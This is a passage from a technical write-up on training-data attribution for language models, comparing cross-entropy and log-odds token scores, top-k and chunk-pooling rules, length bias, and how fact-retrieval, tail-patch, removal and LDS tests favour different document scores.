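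The larger drops don't mean that the methods found the sentences stating the facts. EK-FAC with both changes removed only 28 percent of those sentences. BM25 removed 76 percent of them but lowered accuracy much less. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The log-odds rankings also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the top documents teach the model what kind of answer a relation usually has. If the relation were birthplaces, such documents would teach that the answer is usually a large city.

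Each target in this dataset contains formatting tokens before and after the answer, which the model predicts almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues left these tokens out of the loss. Including them would have made little difference with cross-entropy, because their cross-entropy gradients are close to zero. With log-odds, each would have had a gradient about as large as the answer's, so a developer who uses log-odds on other data has to identify such tokens and exclude them.

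### A probability correction at the wrong level

TRAK's correction factor shows what can go wrong when a token-level quantity becomes a document-level one. TRAK computes gradients of the log-odds and converts the scores to the scale of cross-entropy by multiplying by 1 − p. This is exact for a classifier, which makes one prediction per example, but a language model makes one per token. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, adapts TRAK to language models by adding up the log-odds of all the tokens, but it takes p to be the average probability over the example.

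For example, a 20-token sentence might have 19 tokens with p = 0.99 and one with p = 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the surprising token has a factor of 0.95 and the other 19 have factors of 0.01 each, so the surprising token has 83 percent of the weight. The average probability is 0.943, so the example-level version multiplies all 20 tokens by 0.057. This gives the surprising token 5 percent of the weight, the same as every other token.

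Chang and colleagues tested both versions on their 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Applying the factor to each token gave an MRR of 0.122 and a Recall@10 of 0.194. Applying it to whole examples gave 0.001 on both metrics.

This result counts against using log-odds on pretraining data. Applying the factor to each token turns the log-odds gradient back into exactly the cross-entropy gradient, while applying it to whole examples only rescales each sentence's log-odds gradient. Chang and colleagues found that this rescaling ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect on the results, so the example-level version was close to a plain log-odds score. Cross-entropy gradients therefore worked far better than log-odds gradients in their tests, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found.

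Differences in average token probability may explain the conflict. In CATT, the factor 1 − p averaged less than 0.01 in the documents that stated a fact, so cross-entropy had removed almost all of their signal. In the sentences of Chang and colleagues, it averaged at least 0.6, so most of the signal remained. Switching to log-odds there mainly raised the weight of the few tokens that were easy to predict, which in ordinary text are often word endings, punctuation and stock phrases. The conflict may also come from TRAK's lack of unit normalization or from the number of candidates, which was thousands of times larger than in CATT. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by running log-odds with token selection on a corpus of that size.

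Chang and colleagues also report that TrackStar performs about equally well with cross-entropy and with log-odds (MRR 0.295 and 0.293). This comparison provides little evidence on the question because they applied the token-level factor in the log-odds version, which makes the two gradients mathematically the same.

On CATT, the example-level factor lowered recall for a different reason. Distractors have lower average probabilities than the documents that state the facts, so the factor gave them more weight. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the log-odds scores by it, every method's recall with distractors fell to 0.02 or below. Without distractors, recall fell by at most 0.10.

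### Repeated text under log-odds

Judging from the formula, log-odds could also bring back the problem of repetitive pages. The benchmark can't test this, because its redundancy comes from separately written documents, not from one page that repeats a line.

Under cross-entropy, the 50 copies of a line in the earlier example together counted only about 2.5 times as much as the first copy, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of later copies. The log-odds gradient doesn't have this factor. Its length with respect to the model's raw output scores lies between 1 and 1.41, however confident the model is. All 50 copies could therefore count about equally, and their summed score could approach 50 times the first copy's.

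Top-k aggregation limits this growth. If each copy has one strong token, a page with 50 copies has the same top-10 average as a page with 10. But a page with 10 copies still scores ten times as high as a page that states the same thing once. CATT doesn't expose this problem because each of its function documents shows the function's value for four different inputs and so repeats the answer several times.

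### Choosing the number of tokens

Averaging the five highest token scores (k = 5) ranks the four invented documents as a person looking for the source of the fact would want, with A and D tied for first. Larger values of k change the ranking.

| Document | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short note | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B, slightly relevant throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C, repeated line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
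| D, long text with A's strong tokens | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

At k = 20, A and D tie with the repeated line, and at larger k, C ranks first. The right k depends on how many tokens state the fact, which is usually unknown. On Function Bindings, Yu and colleagues found little difference between the top 3 and the top 10 for the stronger methods. On Rule Routings, the best k was larger, which they take to mean that more tokens matter there. A biography that gives a birthplace in two tokens scoring 4 each would get 4 at k = 2 but 0.8 at k = 10, below the repeated line.

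In CATT, one can choose k by checking recall, because the correct documents are known. In a real corpus they are unknown, so k can't be chosen this way, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that most common attribution methods are sensitive to settings of this kind, and tuning them by retraining takes a lot of compute. One safeguard is to compute the ranking for several values of k, which takes almost no extra compute once the token scores exist, and to distrust documents that appear near the top for only one of them.

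Token selection also doesn't remove length bias entirely, because longer documents have more chances to produce high scores by accident. Yu and colleagues note that the top-k average does not depend on document length as long as k is smaller than the shortest document. That is true of the formula, but the expected score still rises with length. If irrelevant tokens have random scores with a standard deviation of σ, the ten highest average about 1.4σ in a 50-token text and about 2.9σ in a 2,000-token text. This advantage of about two to one is much smaller than under a sum, where the spread of the random totals would be 6.3 times as large for the longer text.

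The top-k average also ignores negative scores. A document with five tokens at 4 and five at −4 has a sum of zero, so deleting it should change nothing to first order, but its top-5 average is 4. The average understates the effect of document B, which has a top-5 average of 0.02 even though deleting it would have twice the effect of deleting A under token-weighted training. Top-k aggregation is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of removing a document, but it suits searches for a passage that a person can read and recognize as the source.

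The sparsity filter of Grosse and colleagues has the opposite effect. It discards a sequence when nearly all its influence comes from one or two tokens. The two rules conflict only in that case, because evidence spread over five or ten tokens easily passes the filter.

The filter is a reason to be careful with very small values of k. If all other tokens score zero, a sequence with one token scoring 20 has the same top-5 average as a sequence with five tokens scoring 4, but Grosse and colleagues often found the first kind irrelevant. A developer could run the filter alongside top-k aggregation and mark the documents it catches for inspection instead of discarding them.

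### Longer answers and pretraining data

Every answer in CATT is a single token, so the choice between cross-entropy and log-odds as the query loss doesn't affect the ranking. Their gradients differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is the same for every document. When an answer has several tokens, this factor varies between them and can change the ranking. Suppose the model splits "Wilmington" into two pieces and predicts the first with probability 0.25 and the second, once it has seen the first, with probability 0.99. Cross-entropy gives the first piece 75 times the weight of the second, while log-odds weights them equally. With log-odds, the search may therefore return texts that teach how to spell the name instead of texts that link it to the right person, though this is also untested.

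CATT's documents are easy to find by matching words, as BM25's scores show, because a fact's function name appears in both its documents and the query. With both changes, the dot product, EK-FAC and the layer-by-layer version of TracIn matched BM25's perfect recall on Function Bindings, while TrackStar reached 0.96 and LoGra 0.92. But these methods would be unnecessary if a word search worked as well. The benchmark in *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, would be a harder test. It has 3,537 made-up Wikipedia-style articles. It includes paraphrases that keep the source's information and articles on the same topic that leave out the answer, so shared words are a weaker clue.

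The fine-tuned models had also lost much of their general ability. Yu and colleagues evaluated one model per task on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The original model scored 49.5 percent, the model trained on functions 31.5 percent, and the one trained with distractors 19.7 percent. Training for twenty passes over only about 116,000 to 135,000 tokens had moved the models far from their starting point, and they had memorized their documents far better than models memorize ordinary pretraining text.

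The same problem may arise in pretraining for very common facts. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top results stated a fact once it occurred more than 10,000 times in C4. They suggest that the model may learn such facts early, leaving small gradients at the end of training. But overall, TrackStar's MRR was only slightly lower for facts the model answered correctly (0.358) than for facts it got wrong (0.379). The gap would probably be larger if learned facts were losing most of their signal.

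Pretraining may also spread the evidence for a fact more widely than CATT does. Sindlinger and colleagues review experiments in which models recalled facts even though the researchers found no training text mentioning both entities. One explanation is that the model learned which answers are common and transferred knowledge from related facts. For such a fact, no document contains the few decisive tokens that top-k aggregation relies on. The highest-scoring tokens would come from texts like the passage about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec's GIFs.

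## Combining chunks into a whole document

Top-k aggregation and the other rules described so far treat a document as one sequence of tokens. In pretraining, however, each gradient may come from a sequence that contains dozens of short web pages or a small part of one novel. To rank documents, a developer must first match each token's score to its document, then combine the scores of a long document's chunks.

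### How documents become training sequences

Document lengths vary enormously. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports a median of 244 tokens for a web corpus and 77,297 for a corpus of books. According to Freeburg, most pretraining still uses a window of 8,192 tokens. About 33 web pages of median length fit into one window, while *Moby-Dick* takes up 35 windows.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of both cases. Reflection AI joined its pretraining documents end to end, with a marker after each, and split the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. It cut long documents at random points that changed with each epoch (one pass through the data) and scattered the pieces. Changing the cuts kept the model from seeing the same windows in every epoch, and scattering the pieces kept one book from dominating several batches in a row. In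 a later training stage, Reflection AI packed whole documents together instead of splitting them, left out any that were too long, and filled the gaps with padding.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia to study how models learn facts. They never put two documents in one chunk, and if a cut would have fallen inside the name of a person or place, they ended the chunk before the name and padded the rest. The model can still lose context because it processes each chunk independently. In their example, an article about the football player Josh Allen takes up two chunks, with his full name in the first and only "Allen" in the second.

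Cuts can therefore change a document's score even when its text stays the same. The tokens just after a cut have lost their earlier context, so the model usually predicts them less well and their gradients are larger. If the cuts move every epoch, the document has no fixed set of chunks, and its score depends on which cuts the attribution software uses. Reflection AI fixed the contents and order of all its pretraining windows in advance and recorded the source document of every span of tokens. A developer with such a record can compute gradients on the windows used in training. Without one, the best substitute is probably to average the document's scores over several random sets of cuts.

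### Splitting a packed window's score

Suppose one window holds three documents: a note that states the fact (score 6), a recipe (score 1), and a match report (score −5). The window's score is 2. If the software gives all three documents a score of 2, the recipe and the match report tie with the note. The note also ranks below any unrelated document with a score of 3.

Token scores add up to the window's score, so when a window contains several documents, one can sum each document's token scores separately. Whether that sum equals the score the document would get on its own depends on the attention mask. Reflection AI lets each token attend only to tokens in its own document and restarts the position count at each new document. Neighboring documents then have no effect on a document's activations or backpropagated errors, so the two scores are equal.

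Without such a mask, the recipe's tokens can attend to the note, so the recipe's predictions depend partly on the note's text, and their errors flow back to the note's positions. The note's score therefore includes some credit or blame for predicting the recipe. Target scores keep the recipe's losses out of the note's score by crediting each loss term to the token the model had to predict, but the recipe's predictions still depend on the note.

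The position score at the marker that ends the note is for predicting the first word of the recipe, which the model can hardly guess. Reflection AI leaves this prediction out of the loss. If the training code includes it in the loss, the developer should leave it out of the note's score.

Before unit normalization, the software has to add up each document's gradient separately. Suppose the note's gradient has length 3, and the gradients of the other two documents add up to a perpendicular vector of length 4. The whole window's gradient then has length 5. Dividing the note's score of 6 by the window's gradient length gives 1.2, but dividing it by the note's own gradient length gives 2. The software can compute the separate sums while it still holds the input and output vectors for every position, but not once it has saved only one compressed matrix per window.

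### Rules for pooling chunk scores

A long document has the opposite problem, because its score is spread over several chunks. Suppose it fills m chunks. Let gⱼ be the gradient of chunk j and Sⱼ its score, which is the sum of its token scores. The simplest pooling rules are:

- Sum: S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ
- Mean: (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) / m
- Maximum: the largest of S₁, …, Sₘ
- Mean of the top r: the average of the r largest chunk scores

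A developer who wants normalized scores can normalize before or after pooling. Normalizing before pooling replaces each Sⱼ with Sⱼ/‖gⱼ‖, where ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of the chunk's gradient, and then applies one of the four rules. Normalizing after pooling gives

(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) / ‖g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ‖

which is the normalized score of the whole document, as if it had been a single sequence. *PARADE* (2020), a paper on document search, makes a similar distinction between combining the scores of passages and combining the vectors that represent them.

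Summing chunk scores is the right way to estimate the effect of deleting a document, provided that training weighted all tokens equally and the chunks' effects add up. The sum is also the only one of the four simple rules whose result doesn't depend on where the document is cut, apart from the effect of losing context at the cuts.

The mean suits a reader who wants documents that are relevant throughout. But when chunk scores are themselves means over tokens, a plain average gives too much weight to tokens in the last chunk, which is usually short. If a 1,050-token document is split into chunks of 500, 500 and 50 tokens, each token in the last chunk gets ten times the weight of a token in the others. Weighting each chunk by its length corrects this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores a whole data source by the mean influence of its documents. In its small preliminary experiments,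 these scores had a negative rank correlation with measured usefulness in several domains. The experiments don't show whether the averaging or the influence estimates caused this.

Taking the maximum assumes that one good chunk is enough to make a document relevant, and it ignores all other chunks, including any with large negative scores. Taking the mean of the top r chunk scores assumes that the evidence appears in about r places. If a document has fewer than r chunks, the developer has to decide whether to divide by r or by the number of chunks. With r = 3, dividing by r would reduce a one-chunk note's score by two-thirds only because the note is short.

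### The four documents in chunks

Cutting the four invented documents into chunks of 500 tokens changes their normalized ranking. As before, every token gradient has length 1, and the gradients within a document are perpendicular except in the repeated line. The gradient of a 500-token chunk of B or D therefore has length √500 ≈ 22.4, half that of the whole document. Each of B's four chunks scores 10, or 0.45 after normalizing. D's five strong tokens all fall in one chunk, which scores 20, or 0.89 after normalizing. D's other three chunks score zero.

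| Document | Chunks | Normalized as a whole | Sum of normalized chunks | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short note | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| B, slightly relevant throughout | 4 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C, repeated line | 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| D, long text with A's strong tokens | 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

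B scores 0.89 and D scores 0.45 as whole documents, but B's best chunk scores 0.45 and D's scores 0.89. D's entire score comes from one chunk whose gradient is half as long as the document's, so its normalized score doubles. B's chunks also have gradients half as long, but each has only a quarter of the document's score, so its normalized score halves. B and D tie if we average their top two chunks, and C and D tie if we average all their chunks.

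The ranking depends on the chunk length. With chunks of L tokens, D's best chunk has a normalized score of 20/√L and B's has 0.02√L. The two scores are equal at 1,000 tokens, so D ranks above B with shorter chunks and below it with longer ones. At 50 tokens, D's best chunk would score 2.83, tying with A.

It also depends on where the cuts fall. If a cut separated three of D's strong tokens from the other two, D's best chunk would score 12, or 0.54 after normalizing. Document search often avoids such splits by letting chunks overlap. *PARADE* uses windows of 225 tokens that start every 200 tokens, so any phrase of up to 25 tokens lies whole in at least one window. Overlap works well with the maximum, but a sum would count about one token in eight twice. The overlapping windows would also differ from the ones the model trained on.

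Without normalization, the maximum gives A and D 20 each, because tokens that score zero don't change a chunk's total. It gives C 25 and B 10. The repeated line ranks first again because 25 copies of it fit into one chunk.

### Long documents still gain from the maximum

A document with many chunks has many chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose chunks irrelevant to the query have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows what each pooling rule then gives for a document containing only such chunks.

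| Chunks | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the mean | Expected maximum | Expected mean of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

As with token scores, noise favors long documents under the sum and short ones under the mean. The maximum also favors long documents, though less strongly than the sum. Averaging the top three chunks doesn't reduce this bias, because the average's expected value for pure noise rises by 1.9 between 4 and 100 chunks, compared with 1.5 for the maximum.

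What matters in a large corpus is how often noise reaches the top of the ranking. A single irrelevant chunk has a score above 3 standard deviations with a probability of 0.00135. The chance that the best of m independent chunks does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^m

An irrelevant document has a 0.5 percent chance of scoring at least 3 if it has 4 chunks and a 12.6 percent chance if it has 100. A score of 3 is therefore strong evidence that a one-chunk note is relevant, but much weaker evidence for a 100-chunk book.

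One correction is to rank documents by this probability instead of by the maximum. However, chunks from one document share a topic and a style, so their scores are correlated, and the formula overstates how many independent chances a book has. Comparing the document with real documents of the same length avoids this problem. A developer can draw, say, 1,000 random documents with the same number of chunks, compute each one's maximum on the same query, and record the share that the candidate beats. With 1,000 comparisons, the method can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand score from a one-in-a-million score, which is a problem when the corpus has millions of documents. It works best for checking a few hundred candidates that another rule has already found.

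Another option is to compare the same document's scores across different queries. If a book's best chunk has a normalized score of 0.3 on a question about a singer's birthplace and about 0.3 on most unrelated questions, the book's length or style probably explains the score. This comparison also identifies short documents that rank highly for every query.

Each of these corrections makes it harder for long documents to rank at the top, even when one of their chunks states the fact. The corrected scores measure how surprising the original score is for a document of that length, which is useful for finding sources but doesn't estimate the effect of deleting the document.

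### Evidence from document search

Document search researchers have compared pooling rules for years because their neural relevance models also take only a limited number of tokens as input. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives results for three rules that pool passage scores from BERT, an early language model. The measure is nDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first 20 results.

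| Rule | News articles, keyword queries | News articles, sentence queries | Web pages, keyword queries | Web pages, sentence queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passage | 0.444 | 0.491 | 0.286 | 0.272 |
| Best passage | 0.469 | 0.529 | 0.293 | 0.262 |
| Sum of passages | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.289 | 0.261 |

When BERT scores each passage, ranking documents by their best passage works about as well as ranking them by the sum of their passage scores in every comparison. Using only the first passage is clearly worse on news articles but slightly better on web pages with sentence queries. The near-tie between the best passage and the sum probably doesn't carry over to influence scores. BERT's passage scores come from a classifier trained to judge relevance, so an irrelevant passage scores close to zero and adds little to the sum. Influence scores of irrelevant chunks vary randomly around zero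 and can add up to a large total in a long document.

*DAPFAM* (2025) tested the sum, the mean, the maximum and the mean of the top three passage scores on patents, which average about 11,000 tokens in its collection. Splitting the patents into passages raised the best nDCG over the first 100 results from 0.306 to 0.338 for a neural search model and from 0.273 to 0.293 for BM25. All the best settings used the maximum or the mean of the top three. The maximum was always best for BM25, while the neural model did best with the mean of the top three when the query and the patents came from the same technical field. The best passage length was 1,024 to 2,048 tokens for the neural model and 4,096 or more for BM25.

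*Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024) describes search methods that add a weighted sum of a document's top sentence scores to the whole document's score from a traditional search formula. An attribution method could similarly combine the score of the best chunk with that of the whole document.

BM25 adjusts for length without pooling. In its usual formula, a word that occurs f times in a document of T tokens contributes in proportion to

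f / (f + k₁(1 − b + bT/T̄))

where T̄ is the average document length. *DAPFAM* uses the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. At b = 0, length has no effect, and at b = 1, it has its full effect. With the common settings, a word that occurs once in a document four times the average length counts 45 percent as much as in an average one.

Applied to influence scores, the same idea would divide a document's summed score by 1 − b + bT/T̄, a compromise between the sum and the mean. At b = 0 this is the sum, and at b = 1 it ranks documents by the mean. If the average length is 1,000 tokens, b = 0.25 gives C 50, B 32, A 26 and D 16, while b = 0.75 gives A 70, C 50, B 23 and D 11. D comes last both times, and any penalty for length puts it below A, which has the same summed score in fewer tokens.

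Nobody appears to have tested these chunk-pooling rules or BM25's partial length normalization on influence scores, whether by retraining or by fact tracing. Yu and colleagues compared ways of combining the token scores within a document, not the scores of separate chunks. Chang and colleagues did use a maximum, but only to label passages as correct. They ran an entailment model on every three-sentence window of a passage and took the highest result, which gives long passages more chances to receive a wrong label. In a manual check of 100 passages of each kind, they found a false positive rate of 13 percent and a false negative rate of 11 percent.

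### Pooling ranks and votes

A single chunk with a very large gradient can dominate a sum or a maximum. Replacing scores with ranks prevents this. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tried ranks on a related problem, combining a training example's influence scores across model layers and validation examples.

Vitel and Chhabra wanted to find mislabeled training examples, so they looked for the lowest scores. For each combination of layer and validation example, their voting rule gives k votes to the lowest-scoring training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Another rule adds up the ranks. Both leave out validation examples that the model got wrong. They then removed the 30 percent of training examples that looked most harmful and retrained. On Mistral 7B, voting gave higher accuracy than the mean on most datasets for TracIn and for DataInf,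 a fast approximation to influence functions. Voting lowered accuracy for cosine similarity, which already limits the size of each score.

One could extend voting to documents by ranking all chunks in the corpus for a query, giving votes to the highest-ranked ones and adding up each document's votes. But this brings back the length problem. In the experiments of Vitel and Chhabra, every training example received a rank from the same number of layers and validation examples, whereas here a document with 100 chunks appears 100 times in the ranking and a note appears once. Among the four invented documents, A has the best normalized chunk, D has the second best, and the four chunks of B take third to sixth place. With k = 5, B wins with 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 votes, while A gets 5 and D gets 4. With k = 3, A wins with 3 votes, while D gets 2 and B gets 1.

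Reciprocal rank fusion, which *DAPFAM* uses to combine the rankings from BM25 and the neural model, has the same difficulty. It adds 1/(K + rank) over the rankings, where K is a constant. Applied to chunks with K = 60, it would give 1/61 = 0.016 to a document with one chunk in first place and 4/160 = 0.025 to a document with four chunks tied in 100th place. With K = 10, the scores would be 0.091 and 0.036, reversing the order. *DAPFAM* chose the K that worked best on labeled data, which a developer tracing an unknown source doesn't have.

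### Removing a whole document

Adding up chunk scores assumes that the effect of deleting a document equals the sum of the effects of deleting each chunk alone. Quirke and colleagues state this assumption for all the methods in their library. It may well be false for chunks that contain the same information. If a biography gives the birthplace in its first chunk and again in its last, the model can still learn the fact if we delete either chunk, but not if we delete both.

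Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. Let uⱼ = H⁻¹gⱼ be the parameter shift associated with chunk j, and let u be the sum of these shifts over the document. If the training set has N chunks of equal weight, deleting the document changes the query's loss by about

∇L(q)ᵀu / N + uᵀH_q u / (2N²)

where H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. The first term is the ordinary influence score, which adds across chunks. The second doesn't, because squaring a sum produces a product for every pair of chunks. These products are positive when two chunks shift the parameters in similar directions and close to zero when the shifts are unrelated.

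Suppose the first term is 0.10 and the second is 0.01 for each of two chunks. Deleting either one raises the query's loss by 0.11, so the separate effects add up to 0.22. If the chunks have identical shifts, u is twice as long, so the second term is four times as large and the total is 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. For ten identical chunks, the separate effects add up to 1.1 and the corrected estimate is 2.0. The formula is unreliable for changes that large, but it shows that the plain sum underestimates the effect of deleting a repetitive document.

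The correction takes little extra computation once the shifts are available. The second term depends only on the sum of the chunks' vectors, so the software can add them and evaluate the term once per document. It has to keep the vectors, though, because the chunk scores alone aren't enough to compute the term.

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate by removing groups of training examples and retraining. Its rank correlation with the true effects was higher than the plain sum's on all six combinations of dataset and model, by up to 0.67. The plain sum's correlation was near zero on the harder combinations. The largest model was an image classifier called ResNet-9. They deliberately chose groups of similar examples. The chunks of a document also share names, topics and style, which is a reason to expect the plain sum to do poorly on them too. But the groups consisted of separate images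 or table rows, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the chunks of one document.

They also used the correction to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it discourages picking examples that are similar to those already chosen. Performance across seven tasks averaged 66.9, compared with 57.3 for selection by plain influence scores and 63.0 for random selection. This supports the idea that interactions matter for language models, though the experiment tested adding examples rather than deleting documents.

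Text within one chunk also interacts through context. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) measures a sentence's influence by deleting it from the training example and recording how much the example's score changes. Deleting a sentence that introduces a person also changes how well the model predicts later sentences about that person. If an example has a score of 0.30, and deleting one sentence lowers it to 0.10 while deleting only the other lowers it to 0.15, the two sentences get 0.20 and 0.15. These add up to 0.35, which is more than the example's score.

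Deleting a document from a packed corpus can affect other documents. If the training code joins documents end to end, removing a 244-token page shifts every later chunk boundary by 244 tokens, so retraining divides thousands of other documents differently. Setting the loss weights of the page's tokens to zero instead leaves the boundaries unchanged.

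## Testing a document score and reading published rankings

Fact retrieval, the tail-patch score, removal with retraining and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) measure different things, and each suits a different way of combining token and chunk scores, so a method can look good or bad just because of the test chosen. Some conclusions drawn from published rankings also hold only for the combining rule that produced those rankings.

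### What each test favors

The conflict appears in the four invented documents: the short note (A), the long text that is slightly relevant throughout (B), the repeated line (C) and the long text with A's strong tokens (D). Suppose that A and D state the fact, training weighted all tokens equally, and the effects of separate tokens add up. The table gives each test's result for four document scores. The LDS column covers all four documents, and the other columns cover the two that each score ranks highest.

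| Document score | Recall@2 | Average tail-patch gain | Removal effect | Removal effect per 1,000 tokens | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.035 | 90 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.225 | 70 | 67 | −0.03 |
| Sum divided by gradient length | 0.5 | 0.21 | 60 | 29 | −0.68 |
| Average of top 5 tokens | 1 | 0.205 | 40 | 20 | −0.52 |

These documents disagree by design. If all texts had the same length, the sum and the mean would tie in every column.

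Fact-retrieval tests usually label a whole passage correct if any part of it states the fact, so D counts as much as A. Only the top-5 average ranks both above the other documents.

To first order, the extra training step in the tail-patch test raises the log-probability of the completion by the step size times the dot product of the query's gradient and the text's gradient. If the training code averages the loss over the text's tokens, this product is the mean of the token scores (without a curvature correction), so the test favors short texts full of relevant tokens. If the code sums the loss, the gain follows the sum, and the sum's two choices would score higher, with an average of 45 against 35 for the mean's. The optimizer can also matter. Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, which by default caps the size of each update, so a passage with a very large gradient may move the model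 less than its gradient implies. That would help cosine similarity in the test.

Removing documents and retraining the model favors summed scores if the experimenter removes a fixed number of documents, and mean scores if the experimenter removes a fixed number of tokens.

The LDS here uses the six possible pairs of documents as its subsets. The sums give B and C a combined score of 90 and A and D a combined score of 40. The means reverse that order, giving B and C 0.07 and A and D 0.41. Over all six pairs, the rank correlation between the means and the true effects is −0.03. If training had weighted each example equally, the true effects would follow the means, so the mean would have an LDS of 1 and the sum an LDS of −0.03.

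### Stating a fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues ran fact retrieval and the tail-patch test on the same rankings, and the results conflicted. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. The last row covers the T-REx sentences annotated as stating the fact.

| Corpus | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
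|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| T-REx | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| T-REx | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| T-REx | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| T-REx | Annotated sentences | – | – | +0.52% |

On C4, BM25's MRR is twice TrackStar's, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. On T-REx, TrackStar's sentences raise it more than sentences that state the fact. This conflict remained when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways, and when they counted only the top-ranked sentence, where TrackStar scored +1.90% and BM25 +0.81%. The score depends heavily on how many texts one averages over. TrackStar's falls from +1.90% for the top sentence to +0.90% for the top ten, so tail-patch scores from papers that use different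 numbers of texts are not comparable.

Chang and colleagues conclude that stating a fact and influencing the model are different properties. They are probably right, but the test also favors TrackStar. The extra training step starts from the finished model, and TrackStar ranks passages by that same model's gradients, so it selects for nearly the quantity that the test measures. A passage that taught the model the fact halfway through training may have little effect in the extra step.

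The results for individual facts fit this explanation. For facts that the model answered correctly, the annotated sentences, which state the fact, raised the probability by 0.32%, less than half the 0.69% from TrackStar's choices. For facts that it got wrong, and so still had to learn, the annotated sentences came much closer, at 1.10% against 1.42%.

BM25 may have an advantage in the retrieval test because Chang and colleagues also accepted sentences in which both names appeared as strings when they prepared the T-REx labels. They note that this slightly favors matching by words. But BM25's lead in MRR is larger on C4, where an entailment model judged the passages, so string matching can't be the main reason for the lead.

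Many of TrackStar's other passages relate to the answer but don't state the fact. Of its top ten passages for each C4 query, 62 percent contained at least part of the answer's name. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40 percent of the passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the fact's two names.

The choice of answer to trace also affects the result. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, searched for the sources of the model's answers, and found a supporting passage in 28.5 percent of cases. For example, the dataset places Victoria Park in Australia, the model placed it in the United Kingdom, and the top passage described the Victoria Park in London. This passage may well explain the model's answer, but a test that accepts only support for the dataset's answer would count the passage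 as an error.

### Removal tests need a token budget

Deleting 100 documents of 2,000 tokens removes 200,000 tokens, while deleting 100 documents of 50 tokens removes 5,000. If a sum picks the first group and a mean picks the second, the model tested for the sum loses 40 times as much text. It may do worse on the query for that reason alone, whether or not the sum found the right documents. A comparison that removed the same number of tokens for both would delete 4,000 of the short documents.

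Equal token budgets aren't neutral either, because they favor the mean. The budget should therefore match the purpose. If the purpose is open, it is better to report results for both kinds of budget.

Each method also needs its own random control, with documents of the same lengths as the ones it selected. Dai and colleagues used such a control when they removed Wikipedia sentences, and Quirke and colleagues matched the number of tokens in their biosecurity experiment.

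In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They then removed a set number of training documents, between 50 and 300, chosen by EK-FAC, by the gradient dot product or at random, and retrained five times for each choice. The table shows the resulting perplexity on test passages, where higher means worse prediction.

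| Documents removed | Random | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

Document length can't explain much of the gap between EK-FAC and the random draw, even if EK-FAC selected longer documents. Removing six times as many random documents raised perplexity by only 0.06. If EK-FAC's 50 documents were six times the average length, the missing text alone should have raised perplexity by about the same amount, but the gap was 0.40. The same quick check works for other published removal tests that report random removal at several sizes.

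### What the datamodeling scores can settle

For GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues report LDS averaged over 50 test passages: 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The 95 percent confidence intervals are ±0.04 for SOURCE and ±0.015 for both EK-FAC and TrackStar, so chance in the choice of retrained models doesn't explain the order.

These figures can't show how much unit normalization worsens TrackStar's result in a test that adds up scores, because TrackStar's gradients were also compressed to 1,024 numbers per module (one of the model's weight matrices), while EK-FAC used full gradients. Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's low score consistent with this compression. A direct test would multiply each cosine by the stored length of the document's gradient, add up the results and recompute the LDS. It would need no new training, because the 400 retrained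 models can be used to test any document score. They could also be used to compare sums with means, but only if the training examples differ in length.

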